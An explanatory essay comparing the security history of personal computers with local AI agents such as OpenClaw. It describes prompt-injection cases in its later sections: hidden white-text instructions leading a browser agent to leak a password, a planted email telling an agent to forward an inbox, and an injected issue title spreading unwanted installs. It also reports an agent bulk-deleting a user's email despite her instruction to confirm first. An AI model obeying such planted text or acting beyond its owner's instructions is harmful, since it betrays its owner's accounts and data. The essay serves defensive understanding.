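# Security lessons from the move to personal computers for widely distributed AI

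## Central computers, personal computers and local AI agents

Between about 1975 and 2005, most of the world's computing moved from central machines run by trained staff to personal machines with no designated administrator. This changed who could attack and the routes attacks took. Repairs arrived late or never, and it was often unclear who was responsible for preventing break-ins. A similar move has begun in artificial intelligence. AI agents, which are programs that let an AI model act through files, commands and accounts, now run on people's own computers, and sometimes the model runs there too. The history of the personal computer is an obvious place to look for warnings, but how well it applies to AI depends on what moved out of the centre in each case.

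### One machine, many users

In a time-sharing system of the 1970s, dozens of people used one computer at once. Each sat at a terminal, a keyboard with a printer or screen and little or no computing power of its own. The computer was in a machine room, perhaps in another building. Its processor spent a fraction of a second on each person's job in turn, so everyone seemed to have the machine to themselves. Users logged in with an account name and password. The account determined which files they could open, how much disk space they had and, on many systems, whose budget paid for the processor time.

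The staff did everything else. Operators changed tapes, made backups and restarted the machine after a crash. Systems programmers installed the operating system and shared software, and when they replaced a faulty program, all users got the new version the next time they ran it. The system logged who connected, when and for how long, partly for billing. The staff could read that log, stop a runaway job from the console or close an account. An administered system is a computer like this, where designated staff rather than users manage the software, accounts, logs and repairs.

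*History of Computer Security*, a set of university lecture slides by Tamrawi, traces computer security to the multi-user systems of the 1960s. These systems needed ways to protect the system from its users and the users from each other, and some of these protections were built into the hardware. In the 1970s, according to the slides, professionals managed both the computers and their security.

### One machine, one user

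The Apple II went on sale in June 1977 for $1,298, and the IBM PC followed in August 1981, starting at $1,565. Small computers already existed, but these two helped spread them from hobbyists to offices and homes. Time magazine, which named the computer its "Machine of the Year" for 1982, put sales of personal computers at 724,000 in 1980, 1.4 million in 1981 and an expected 2.8 million in 1982. Household ownership grew more slowly, from about 8 percent of American households in 1984 to 51 percent in 2000, according to the US Census Bureau.

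Whoever bought an early personal computer became its operator, systems programmer and security officer, usually without realizing it. The machine had no accounts, because it had only one user, and it kept no log that anyone would have read. Software came on floppy disks from a shop, a magazine or a friend, and a faulty program stayed faulty until the owner got a corrected copy. A computer like this, which only its owner maintains, is an unmanaged machine.

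Much of the appeal of personal computers was freedom from IT staff. Tamrawi's slides call this "liberation from control by the IT department" and describe the accompanying belief that a computer with one user and no classified data needed no security. That was a fair judgement for a spreadsheet machine with no network connection, but not after the 1990s, when people connected these machines, which had lost their defences in the 1980s, to an Internet where anyone could send them anything.

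Tamrawi sees a general pattern in which a cheap technology spreads first through uses that do not need security and later becomes the platform for sensitive work, by which time security is hard to restore. This simplifies the history a little, because many employers brought their office PCs back under administrators' control once the machines shared a network, leaving fully unmanaged computers mostly in homes. It is still fair to ask whether the pattern applies to AI agents, which were given access to people's email and passwords without first spreading through lower-risk uses.

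### The parts of an AI agent

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and uses them to turn input text into output text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anyone who has the file and a big enough computer can run the model.

Most people use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and which they reach over the network. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, notes that such releases do not necessarily include the training data, source code or training methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data required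 by the standard definition of open source AI. So someone who downloads a model can run and alter it, but has no good way to find out what it was trained on.

The two terms overlap, which causes some confusion about how widely AI has been distributed. A company can put an open-weight model on its own servers and sell access to it, and many do. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, a firm whose gateway passes developers' requests on to various models. The open-weight share of that traffic rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026. Because a gateway mostly forwards requests to data centres, this rise shows that developers are choosing open-weight models more often, but it is very little evidence that they are running them on private machines.

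A model by itself only produces text. The ordinary software around it, the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions, and a local AI agent is a harness on the user's own machine with a model behind it. The two work in a loop:

1. The owner asks for something, say a summary of last month's invoices.
2. The harness sends the request to the model with a list of the tools available, such as reading a file or running a command.
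3. The model returns text that names a tool and what to use it on.
4. The harness runs the tool on the owner's machine, with whatever permissions the owner has granted, and sends the result back to the model.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns an answer instead of another tool request. With a hosted model, the text in steps 2 and 3 crosses the network, but the action in step 4 does not.

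### Who can watch, change and stop an agent

That loop can run in three arrangements, which differ a good deal in who has power over them.

| Arrangement | Who can watch it | Who can change it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent calling a hosted model | The owner, on the machine; the provider, for whatever text reaches the model | The owner, for the harness; the provider, for the model | The owner, by stopping the program; the provider, by refusing requests or closing the account |
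| Local agent running downloaded weights | The owner | The owner, for both harness and weights | The owner |
| Either of these on a machine managed by an employer | The employer's staff, as well as anyone listed above | The staff, through the software and settings they control; a provider can still change a hosted model | The staff, by blocking or removing the agent; a provider can still cut off a hosted model |

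The first arrangement is still centralised, much like the 1970s machine room. Many people share one model through named accounts, and a professional staff maintains it and can log their requests. If the provider finds a fault in the model, it can replace it for every customer without any of them having to install anything.

A terminal could only type and print, whereas a local agent acts on the text that the provider's model sends back, using the owner's files and passwords, on a computer that the provider does not run. The provider sees a file only if the harness sends it. It cannot restore what the agent has deleted or repair a harness that somebody else wrote. Only the part of the AI that takes actions has been decentralised. Any lesson from the PC that depends on there being no centre at all will therefore fail here, or hold only for the harness.

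Downloaded weights are the arrangement closest to the home PC of the 1980s, with no central control. The developer can publish a better version but cannot control existing copies, and their owners can alter them in ways the developer tried to prevent. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails, the trained refusals meant to keep a model from helping with dangerous requests.

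The employer's machine comes closest to an administered system, but the employer's administration covers only the computers it manages. If an employee installs an agent on a personal laptop, that case belongs in one of the first two rows.

The table lists powers the owner has, but people do not use most of them and sometimes cannot use them in time. An operator in 1975 would have been sitting at the console, while the owner of a local agent may be away from the computer it runs on. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, when it began deleting her email in bulk. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she had told it to confirm before acting, could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer it was on.

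### How good the downloadable models are

The better the models people can download, the more the second arrangement matters. Their quality is usually measured by how far they lag behind closed models, which are hosted models whose developers don't release the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score on an index of capability tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

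The 93-day lag is not constant. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will keep growing until someone releases a better model. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the best existing models is longer than the lag behind the best ones on sale.

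Most other measurements show a longer lag than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI puts the four-month lag at 8 points on its own capability index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in hacking ability probably matters most for security, and it is longer still. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight model on hacking tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI safety institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months in an analysis that Semafor reported in August. A lag of half a year gives defenders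 little time before a capability that providers can monitor becomes one that nobody can monitor.

The shorter estimates may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers, knowingly or not, tune their models to questions they can see.

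Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing also varies widely between tests. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working at a computer's command line, according to the developer's announcement on Kimi's website. That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that draws on how real users' agent sessions went. The work agents do on people's own machines seems closer to those sessions than to Terminal-Bench.

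### What hardware they need

None of these leading models fits on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). It uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), which saves computation, but the machine still has to store them all. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the file is about 5.6 terabytes. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces it to about 1.4 terabytes, with some loss of accuracy. 问舟 concludes that a single machine with a consumer graphics card has basically no chance of running the model. Holding even the compressed file would take nearly sixty cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone may download the model, but in practice it will be run by companies and well-funded groups.

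A person can run a model like Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, at home. It has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks it first among 135 open-weight models in its size class. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) finds that a compressed version works on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, such as the older RTX 3090, and runs comfortably with 32.

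Qwen 3.8 27B is slow on personal computers, though. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) ran it from a 17-gigabyte file on a high-end laptop and a small desktop machine. A single drawing took 21 minutes at the default settings, most of it spent on about 22,000 tokens of reasoning, though lower settings are available. *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports tests in which a $4,000 computer produced 19.8 tokens a second for one user, which is tolerable for a conversation but tedious for an agent that has to take a hundred steps.

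In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best model that runs on one server scored ten index points below the overall leader, and the best that runs on one graphics card scored twenty-three below. For now, someone who wants the most capable agent on a home computer has to call a hosted model and rely on its provider.

This could change fairly quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that gap still holds, models running on a good home computer will match today's hosted models on benchmarks some time in 2027. Matching them in everyday use may take longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks.

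## What central administration protected and personal computers lacked

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how, and what needs protecting. Security specialists who studied shared computers worried most about insiders with legitimate accounts, whose programs ran on the same machine as everyone else's. A personal computer had only one user, so that threat seemed to disappear, and manufacturers left out the defences against it.

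### Protecting users from one another

Before time-sharing, military computers ran jobs one after another and were protected mainly by isolation. The whole computer sat in a secure place, and operators could erase or remove one job's secrets before loading the next. Remote terminals and shared memory ended that isolation. In 1967 the US Department of Defense set up a task force to work out what should replace it, and *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) presented the results. The report was confidential until 1975 and reached general readers only in 1979.

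Anyone who could alter a shared operating system could reach everyone's files, so protecting users from one another required protecting the system from all of them. The more freely users could program, the greater the danger and the harder the system was to protect. Ware ranked systems on a scale from those where users could only choose among ready-made queries to those where they could write any program in any language. Personal computers would later give every owner the freedom to program.

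Ware wanted systems at the dangerous end of the scale to have hardware with two operating states. Ordinary programs would run in the user state, and the supervisor, the core of the operating system that allocates the machine's resources, would run in the supervisor state. A program in the user state could not start a disk or printer operation by itself, alter the registers that confined it to its own part of memory, or switch off a security check. If it tried, the hardware would stop it and return control to the supervisor.

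A programming mistake could set off the same alarm as an attack, though. Ware suggested making the user wait before continuing, perhaps for a minute, or for ten seconds if the security officer had confirmed that the user was debugging a program. Users who kept triggering the alarm would wait longer, and the security officer would eventually be notified.

This officer was one of several staff whose jobs Ware described. The officer entered each person's access rights into the system and watched the log of who had opened or changed what. The log also recorded the officer's own actions, and the job brought no automatic right to read classified files.

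Ware was writing for the military, but commercial computer centres got similar advice. IBM's *Data Security Controls and Procedures* (1976) told managers to keep the computer staff separate from the users and to involve more than one person in any change to the program library, the installation's collection of software. Staff were to log those changes and compare the library with earlier versions. The logs helped to show who had done what, and the checks on the library also controlled which programs got onto the machine.

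### The reference monitor

Not everyone took hostile users seriously. Schafer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, recalls writing a small program called CANCER with a couple of colleagues. It took over a shared machine's operating system, rearranged the storage that held other people's programs and altered the system's internal tables to make room for the group's own work. When it failed to finish within its time slice, the machine crashed. Other users were angry, but the episode was treated as college kids having fun.

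*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) found much the same attitude among the designers of commercial computers. They had assumed a benign environment, so their protections could contain accidents but would not stop a determined attacker. Every team known to have tested such a system by trying to break into it had succeeded.

Anderson's study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. At the time, it had to run separate computers or clear every user for the most secret data on the computer they shared. Anderson thought solving this problem might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40 percent.

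The proposed solution was the reference monitor, a small trusted part of the system that checks every program's attempt to use a file, a device or another program. It uses a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the allowed actions, such as reading, writing or running. When a clerk's program tries to change the payroll file, the monitor checks the clerk's row under "payroll" and permits the change only if "write" is listed there.

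A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

1. No program can tamper with it.
2. It checks every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Size matters because reviewers who cannot examine the whole monitor have no way of knowing whether it meets the other two requirements.

Anderson checked GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer, against these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the supervisor, which did this with that check suspended. The supervisor itself could be counted as the monitor, but with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Test teams had also broken into it several times. Anderson thought that every other commercial system was open to similar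 criticism.

So the administered systems of the 1970s were less secure than a comparison with the PC might suggest. Their hardware could stop a careless user but often not a skilled and hostile one. The rest of the protection came from locked rooms, vetted users and staff who might notice something odd. Even a perfect reference monitor would have needed these safeguards, since it relies on users being correctly identified and on nobody tampering with the equipment. When personal computers arrived, they lacked the hardware protection, and in most homes nobody vetted users or watched for problems.

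### What the personal computer left out

Dennis Steinauer described the gap in the National Bureau of Standards' *Security of Personal Computer Systems*, a guide for managers and users issued in January 1985. The typical PC lacked three hardware mechanisms that larger computers had had for a long time:

- separate processor states, which let the hardware treat the operating system differently from an ordinary program
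- privileged instructions, which only trusted system code may carry out, such as those that read and write disks
- memory protection, which keeps programs out of the parts of memory that belong to the system

These mechanisms depend on one another. A processor can block a privileged instruction only if it tracks which state it is in, and memory limits are useless if any program can run the instruction that changes them. Steinauer concluded that without these mechanisms, it was virtually impossible to stop a program from modifying the operating system and bypassing any security it had.

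On the original IBM PC, the process was short:

1. At start-up, the PC copied its operating system, DOS, from disk into the same memory that programs would use.
2. A table at the bottom of memory held the addresses of the routines that served the keyboard, the disk and other devices.
3. A program that the owner started could write to any address in memory, including that table.
4. If it replaced one of those addresses with an address of its own, the processor would run the program's code at the next keystroke or disk request.

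Sidekick, a popular notepad and calculator that Borland released in 1984, intercepted the keyboard so that it could pop up over whatever else was on the screen. Many other useful programs did something similar, and neither DOS nor the processor had a way to distinguish this from an attack. A program could also change the copy of DOS on the disk, and that change would survive a restart.

Security software added afterwards was easy to bypass. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guideline on Office Automation Security* (1986) gives the example of starting the computer from another disk that held a copy of the operating system without the security package. The Center still considered such packages worth having because they prevented accidents. At that point, no office computer had met even the requirements of class C1, the lowest passing grade on the US Defense Department's security scale.

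The National Bureau of Standards guide identified four differences between PCs and larger machines, including missing hardware and physical access. A large computer cost enough to justify a protected room, but a PC worth about $2,000 sat on a desk, where anyone could open the case and remove the circuit board that a security product relied on.

An intruder could also find something worth taking much more easily on a PC than on a shared computer. A shared computer might hold thousands of people's files, many of them raw and hard to interpret, while a PC held one person's memos, reports and spreadsheets, nearly finished and readable with familiar software. Steinauer compared the PC to a desk or filing cabinet and hoped owners would see the need to lock it.

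PC users took over work that trained staff had done, including backups, and tended to start making backups only after losing something important. Logs were of limited value on a PC because the user could alter or delete them. Some users also stored passwords for the office mainframe in their communications software, so the mainframe's security depended on who had access to the PC.

### From hostile users to hostile programs

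Steinauer lists five threats: environmental hazards, equipment failure, software failure, errors and omissions, and disgruntled or dishonest personnel. The list does not include programs that copy themselves.

This omission was reasonable at the time for a machine with one user and no network, whose owner could lock the floppy disks in a drawer. Such a machine even looked like a return to safer times. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, had written that secrets were handled safely in earlier years because computers served one user at a time.

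Steinauer's National Bureau of Standards guide rejects the argument that a single-user machine needs no elaborate security. It gives two reasons: offices shared PCs because they could not afford to leave them idle, and a hard disk could not be put away in a drawer. But both reasons concern one user getting at another's data. Managers worried most that someone would use a PC to break into the mainframe. Steinauer answered that a PC was hardly more dangerous in that respect than an ordinary terminal.

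There had been some warning that programs could also be a threat. Fred Cohen had demonstrated viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs, in experiments in 1983 and 1984. Pfleeger's *Computer Security from the Trojan Wars to the Present* dates the first attacks on the Apple II to 1981 and the first PC virus, Brain, to 1986. Pfleeger's slides also cite a 1971 argument by the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Lampson wrote that the usual reason for protection was to guard one user against another's malice or mistakes, and that the case for guarding one program against another is just as strong.

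By December 1986 the National Computer Security Center was telling users to avoid software from unauthorized sources and to make sure that any new program had been thoroughly tested somewhere it could do no damage. The advice was sensible, but to follow it, office workers had to do what a computer centre's staff had done with the program library, using machines that could not contain a harmful program.

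The old defences checked which user was running a program, so they gave little protection against harmful programs that owners ran themselves. On a shared computer the attacker has an account, so the system can identify the attacker's program and deny it access to the payroll file. A program that an owner has copied from a friend's disk runs under the owner's identity. If a reference monitor checks only that identity, it will let the program delete any letters on the disk that the owner may delete. Pfleeger makes a similar point about hostile code from web pages, which runs with its victim's privileges.

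A reference monitor could also restrict individual programs if Anderson's table had a row for each program as well as for each user. But somebody would have to fill in those rows, deciding that a game may save its scores but not read the tax records, and few owners would have had the knowledge or patience. Much later, manufacturers made many of these decisions for owners through app stores and locked devices.

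### What came back, and where

The missing hardware was available sooner than the 1985 guide might suggest. Intel's 80286 processor, which had privilege levels and memory protection, went on sale in 1982, and IBM put it in a PC in August 1984. DOS made no real use of these features because existing programs relied on unrestricted access to the machine. In 1986 the National Computer Security Center noted that suitable processors existed and that computers built around them could earn much higher security ratings. From then on, the obstacles were mostly software and the disruption of breaking programs that people had already bought.

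Windows NT, which Microsoft released in 1993, ran ordinary programs in the user state, gave each its own protected area of memory, and recorded who could read or change each file. Its designers named one component the Security Reference Monitor. In 1995 the Defense Department's evaluators rated NT 3.5 at C2, one grade above C1, but only for machines with no network connection.

NT never came close to meeting Anderson's third requirement. Its privileged code was far larger than the supervisor Anderson had thought too big to verify, and it included device drivers from many other companies.

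NT also needed more memory than most home computers had, so home users got Windows 95 and its successors. These systems used some of the processor's protection but left parts of the system's memory open to programs so that older software would still run. Files had no owners, and although Windows 95 could ask for a password at start-up, anyone could skip it by pressing Cancel.

Windows XP brought NT's protections to home users in October 2001. It offered limited accounts, whose users could run programs but not change the system. However, the accounts that people created during setup were administrator accounts, with no password unless the owner added one. Many programs also failed to work properly from a limited account because their developers had assumed that the programs could write anywhere. Most owners therefore had little reason to switch, and any program they ran could still alter the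 operating system because it had administrator rights. Windows Vista reduced this risk in 2007 by running an administrator's programs with ordinary rights until the owner approved a request for more.

Employers recovered more of the protections of central administration than home users did, and recovered them earlier. On a Windows NT network, IT staff could keep user accounts on a central server and decide who had administrator rights on each PC. From 1994 Microsoft sold a product for installing software remotely and listing what was on each machine. Windows 2000 added Group Policy, which let IT staff write a setting once and apply it to thousands of computers, and Windows XP let them also control which programs people could run. Not every employer used these powers fully, and some gave all their workers administrator rights because an important program required it.

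| Protection | Home PC with Windows XP's usual settings | PC managed by an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processor states and memory protection | Yes | Yes, from 1993 if the employer chose NT |
| Barrier between the user's programs and the operating system | Weak, because the user was normally an administrator | Yes, if staff gave users limited accounts |
| Control over which programs may run | The owner's judgement | Staff could set rules |
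| Someone to read the logs and check the backups | Nobody but the owner | Staff, if the employer paid for them |
| Protection of a user's files from that user's own programs | Very little | Very little, unless staff blocked the program |

Personal computers regained by default the protections that Microsoft could build in once and ship with every copy. Protections that needed someone's continuing attention returned only where there was an administrator.

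Neither kind did much to protect people's files from programs they had chosen to run. Windows 2000 and XP had a command for starting a program under a different account, so a cautious owner could have run a suspect program under a separate account with no access to anything important. Few home users are likely to have known about the command. Like any other program, a local AI agent can do whatever the account that started it can do, unless someone confines it.

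## What a local AI agent can do with its owner's authority

OpenClaw is the best-documented example of an agent that acts with its owner's permissions. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. In the last week of January 2026 he renamed it Moltbot and then OpenClaw, after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May 2026 more than 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it, making it the site's sixth most-starred project. Stars are more like bookmarks than installations, so the count doesn't show how many people use OpenClaw.

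### The parts of OpenClaw

During set-up, the owner connects OpenClaw to a separate model, usually a hosted one. The centre of the harness is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine and connects the model to tools and chat apps. The owner sends the gateway messages through WhatsApp or Telegram, or opens the control panel it provides as a web page. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes the gateway as the broker of trust between all the other parts, so an attacker who takes it over can reach everything it connects.

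To act for its owner, OpenClaw needs the owner's logins for email and other services, and the key that charges model use to the owner's account. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, added a protected store for these credentials but did not encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

Skills give the agent further abilities. Each one has a script that does the work and a plain-language description of how to use it (*VeriGrey*, 2026). The agent reads the descriptions to decide which skill fits a request. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public library, and some people have published malicious ones. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 37,200 skills there in late March. The second most downloaded skill lets an agent find and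 add other skills by itself.

### One harmless request

Suppose the owner is on a train and asks the agent, through WhatsApp, to check the morning's email and put any appointments in the calendar.

1. WhatsApp delivers the message to the gateway. If the agent also belongs to a group chat, other people's messages arrive the same way.
2. The gateway adds the chat history, the skills and the list of permitted tools, and sends everything to the model. Strangers wrote many of the skill descriptions, and the history may include text from web pages the agent read last week.
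3. The model asks for the new email. The gateway logs in with the stored credentials and fetches it. Anybody who knows the owner's address could have written some of this text.
4. The gateway sends the emails to the model. One is from a dentist, with a link to the new appointment time, so the model asks to open the link. The text of that web page now goes to the model as well.
5. The model asks for a new calendar entry. The gateway creates it and tells the owner.

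The model may have read several thousand words by other people before acting on the owner's one-sentence request. The email and calendar services cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's, because the gateway used the owner's login.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, and the agent obeys the text as if the agent's owner had written it. In the example above, one of the emails might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to another address.

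Steve Newman's *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, published in Second Thoughts, describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment by writing them in white text on a white background. When they asked Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, to summarize the page, the agent followed the instructions, generating a temporary password for a test account and sharing it with the supposed attacker.

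Commands in an email can influence an agent because its model receives instructions and data in one stream of tokens. The harness can label which part came from the owner, and developers train models to respect the labels, but this only makes a model more likely to ignore the email's commands. A processor's memory protection is much more reliable because the hardware stops any program that tries to access memory outside its permitted area.

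Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent, and McKerchar, in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, doubts that their version of the problem can be solved at all.

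How often agents resist attacks depends heavily on the task and on how many attempts the attacker gets. In February 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model. In a restricted coding environment, every attack failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. These rates are probably out of date, because Anthropic has released several stronger models since. The effect of repeated attempts still matters for any agent that reads email, because sending another email costs nothing.

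In an early test cited by Chen and colleagues, OpenClaw's own protections stopped only 17 percent of 47 attacks. The attacks were of several kinds, so the figure doesn't measure protection against prompt injection alone.

Developers and government agencies mostly talk about reducing the risk of prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it might never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is, and advised designers to limit the damage a successful attack could do. OpenAI wrote the same month that the problem was unlikely to ever be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people.

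### Installations reachable from the internet

Some attackers don't need to trick the model, because the owner has left the agent's control panel exposed. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of these panels on the public internet. According to MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, he could read the credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. He could also give the agent orders through its chat window, which led to full control of the container, the isolated part of the machine where it ran. In a Twitter/X post quoted by Krebs on Security, O'Reilly warned that an intruder could also read months of private messages and change what the owner saw.

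OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But people want to use their agent from anywhere, and the easiest way, Cruz found in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, was often to rent a cloud server and open the agent's panel to the internet. Owners who got a security error tended to work around it. OpenClaw did require a password or token for outside connections, but accepted the single letter "a".

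Several companies have counted these installations by scanning the internet, using different methods. For *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys searched for the titles of the control panel's web page. Cruz's company, Bitsight, scanned OpenClaw's usual network port every day and added up the distinct installations. SecurityScorecard matched the panel's icon and searched certificates and domain records, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*. It also ran a live dashboard that updated every 15 minutes, according to its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. SecurityScorecard's highest figure appeared in a February news story, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

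Later counts used Censys data. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) searched that data for responses characteristic of OpenClaw on four ports. *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) took their figures from Censys's annual report.

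| Date in 2026 | Count | Source | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Panels with either of two older page titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz | Distinct installations seen on any day of the period |
| 9 February | 40,214 | *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* | Installations, on 28,663 internet addresses |
| February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Installations, in a running count |
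| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Installations that had answered a recent scan |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Pogorelec | Control panels |
| Published in October | Over 54,000 | Sabin | Control panels |

The counts differ partly because the number grew. Censys saw it rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, so a count taken a few days later could be much higher. The units also differ, since some counts are of addresses and others are of installations, and one address can host several installations.

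SecurityScorecard's figure rose from 40,214 to over 135,000 within the same month, while Bitsight's daily scans up to 8 February had found little more than 30,000 in total. Growth does not easily explain this rise. A dashboard that added new sightings without removing dead ones would produce a jump like this, and so would a wider set of search terms.

CyberDesserts's conclusion that exposure fell by about 53 percent in six weeks as owners fixed their settings seems doubtful. The fall appears only in a comparison between another company's count of 135,000 and CyberDesserts's own 63,070. The three Censys counts from January to early April rise, although they used different searches. The October figure does suggest a decline after April. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a much higher estimate of about 500,000 for late March but gives no method for it, so tens of thousands on any one day is the safer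 estimate.

An attacker who can reach a panel cannot necessarily get into it. Censys found that most panels still required a token. SecurityScorecard classed 63 percent of the 40,214 deployments it observed as exploitable, but it flagged only 12,812, about a third of the total, as letting an attacker run commands remotely. Many of the rest were outdated installations.

The counts are also weak evidence about agents on home computers. About half of the installations in the March data were on the cloud services of three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A scan could count an experiment on a rented server with nothing connected to it, but would usually miss an agent on a laptop behind an ordinary home router, even if that agent had access to its owner's bank account.

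People also expose servers that run downloaded models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. They found 10,473 reachable servers on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 on 13 February 2026. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, about a quarter of them on only one day. This running total was more than nine times the final day's count, even though the same people used the same method for both.

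Ollama has no built-in password protection, so anyone who reaches one of these servers can use its computing power or delete its models. Taking over an agent is more serious, because a model server by itself has no email login or tools for acting on the owner's accounts. Like OpenClaw, Ollama listens only locally in a normal installation, but its version for Docker, a system for running software in containers, opens it to the network. Of the addresses whose registered names hinted at their use, 57 percent belonged to cloud and hosting companies and about 15 percent to home internet connections.

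Exposure is growing across AI software. Pogorelec reports that Censys counted 267,915 addresses with any of 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up 63 percent in nine months.

### The Windows 95 comparison

The title of Newman's essay refers to an operating system that stayed open to the programs it ran so that older software would still work. Microsoft and the antivirus companies could only block one trick at a time, and virus writers kept finding new ones until Microsoft moved its customers to Windows NT and its successors.

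Newman argues that agents are insecure for the same reason as PCs. They are useful because they can do almost anything, and developers are again blocking attacks one by one. Writing in 2025, he knew of no serious prompt injection attack outside researchers' tests. He noted that viruses took 10 to 15 years to become a serious problem for PCs, and he expected attacks on agents to become one sooner.

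In January 2026 an attacker put an instruction in the title of a problem report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and an AI agent that sorted those reports read it. After the attacker exploited several other flaws, thousands of computers received a copy of OpenClaw that their owners had not asked for, according to Krebs on Security.

The comparison works well for default settings. Windows XP made its owners administrators by default, and OpenClaw 2.0 leaves its sandbox, a restricted area for running untrusted code, off by default. The same release made installation easier, which will probably bring in more people who never look at that setting.

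Inexperienced people also run these agents. Steinberger himself warned that "most non-techies should not install this". The set-up program displays warnings too, but Cruz thinks most users click through them. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs, said he would not use such an agent without isolating it first, but that many people were simply starting it on their laptops.

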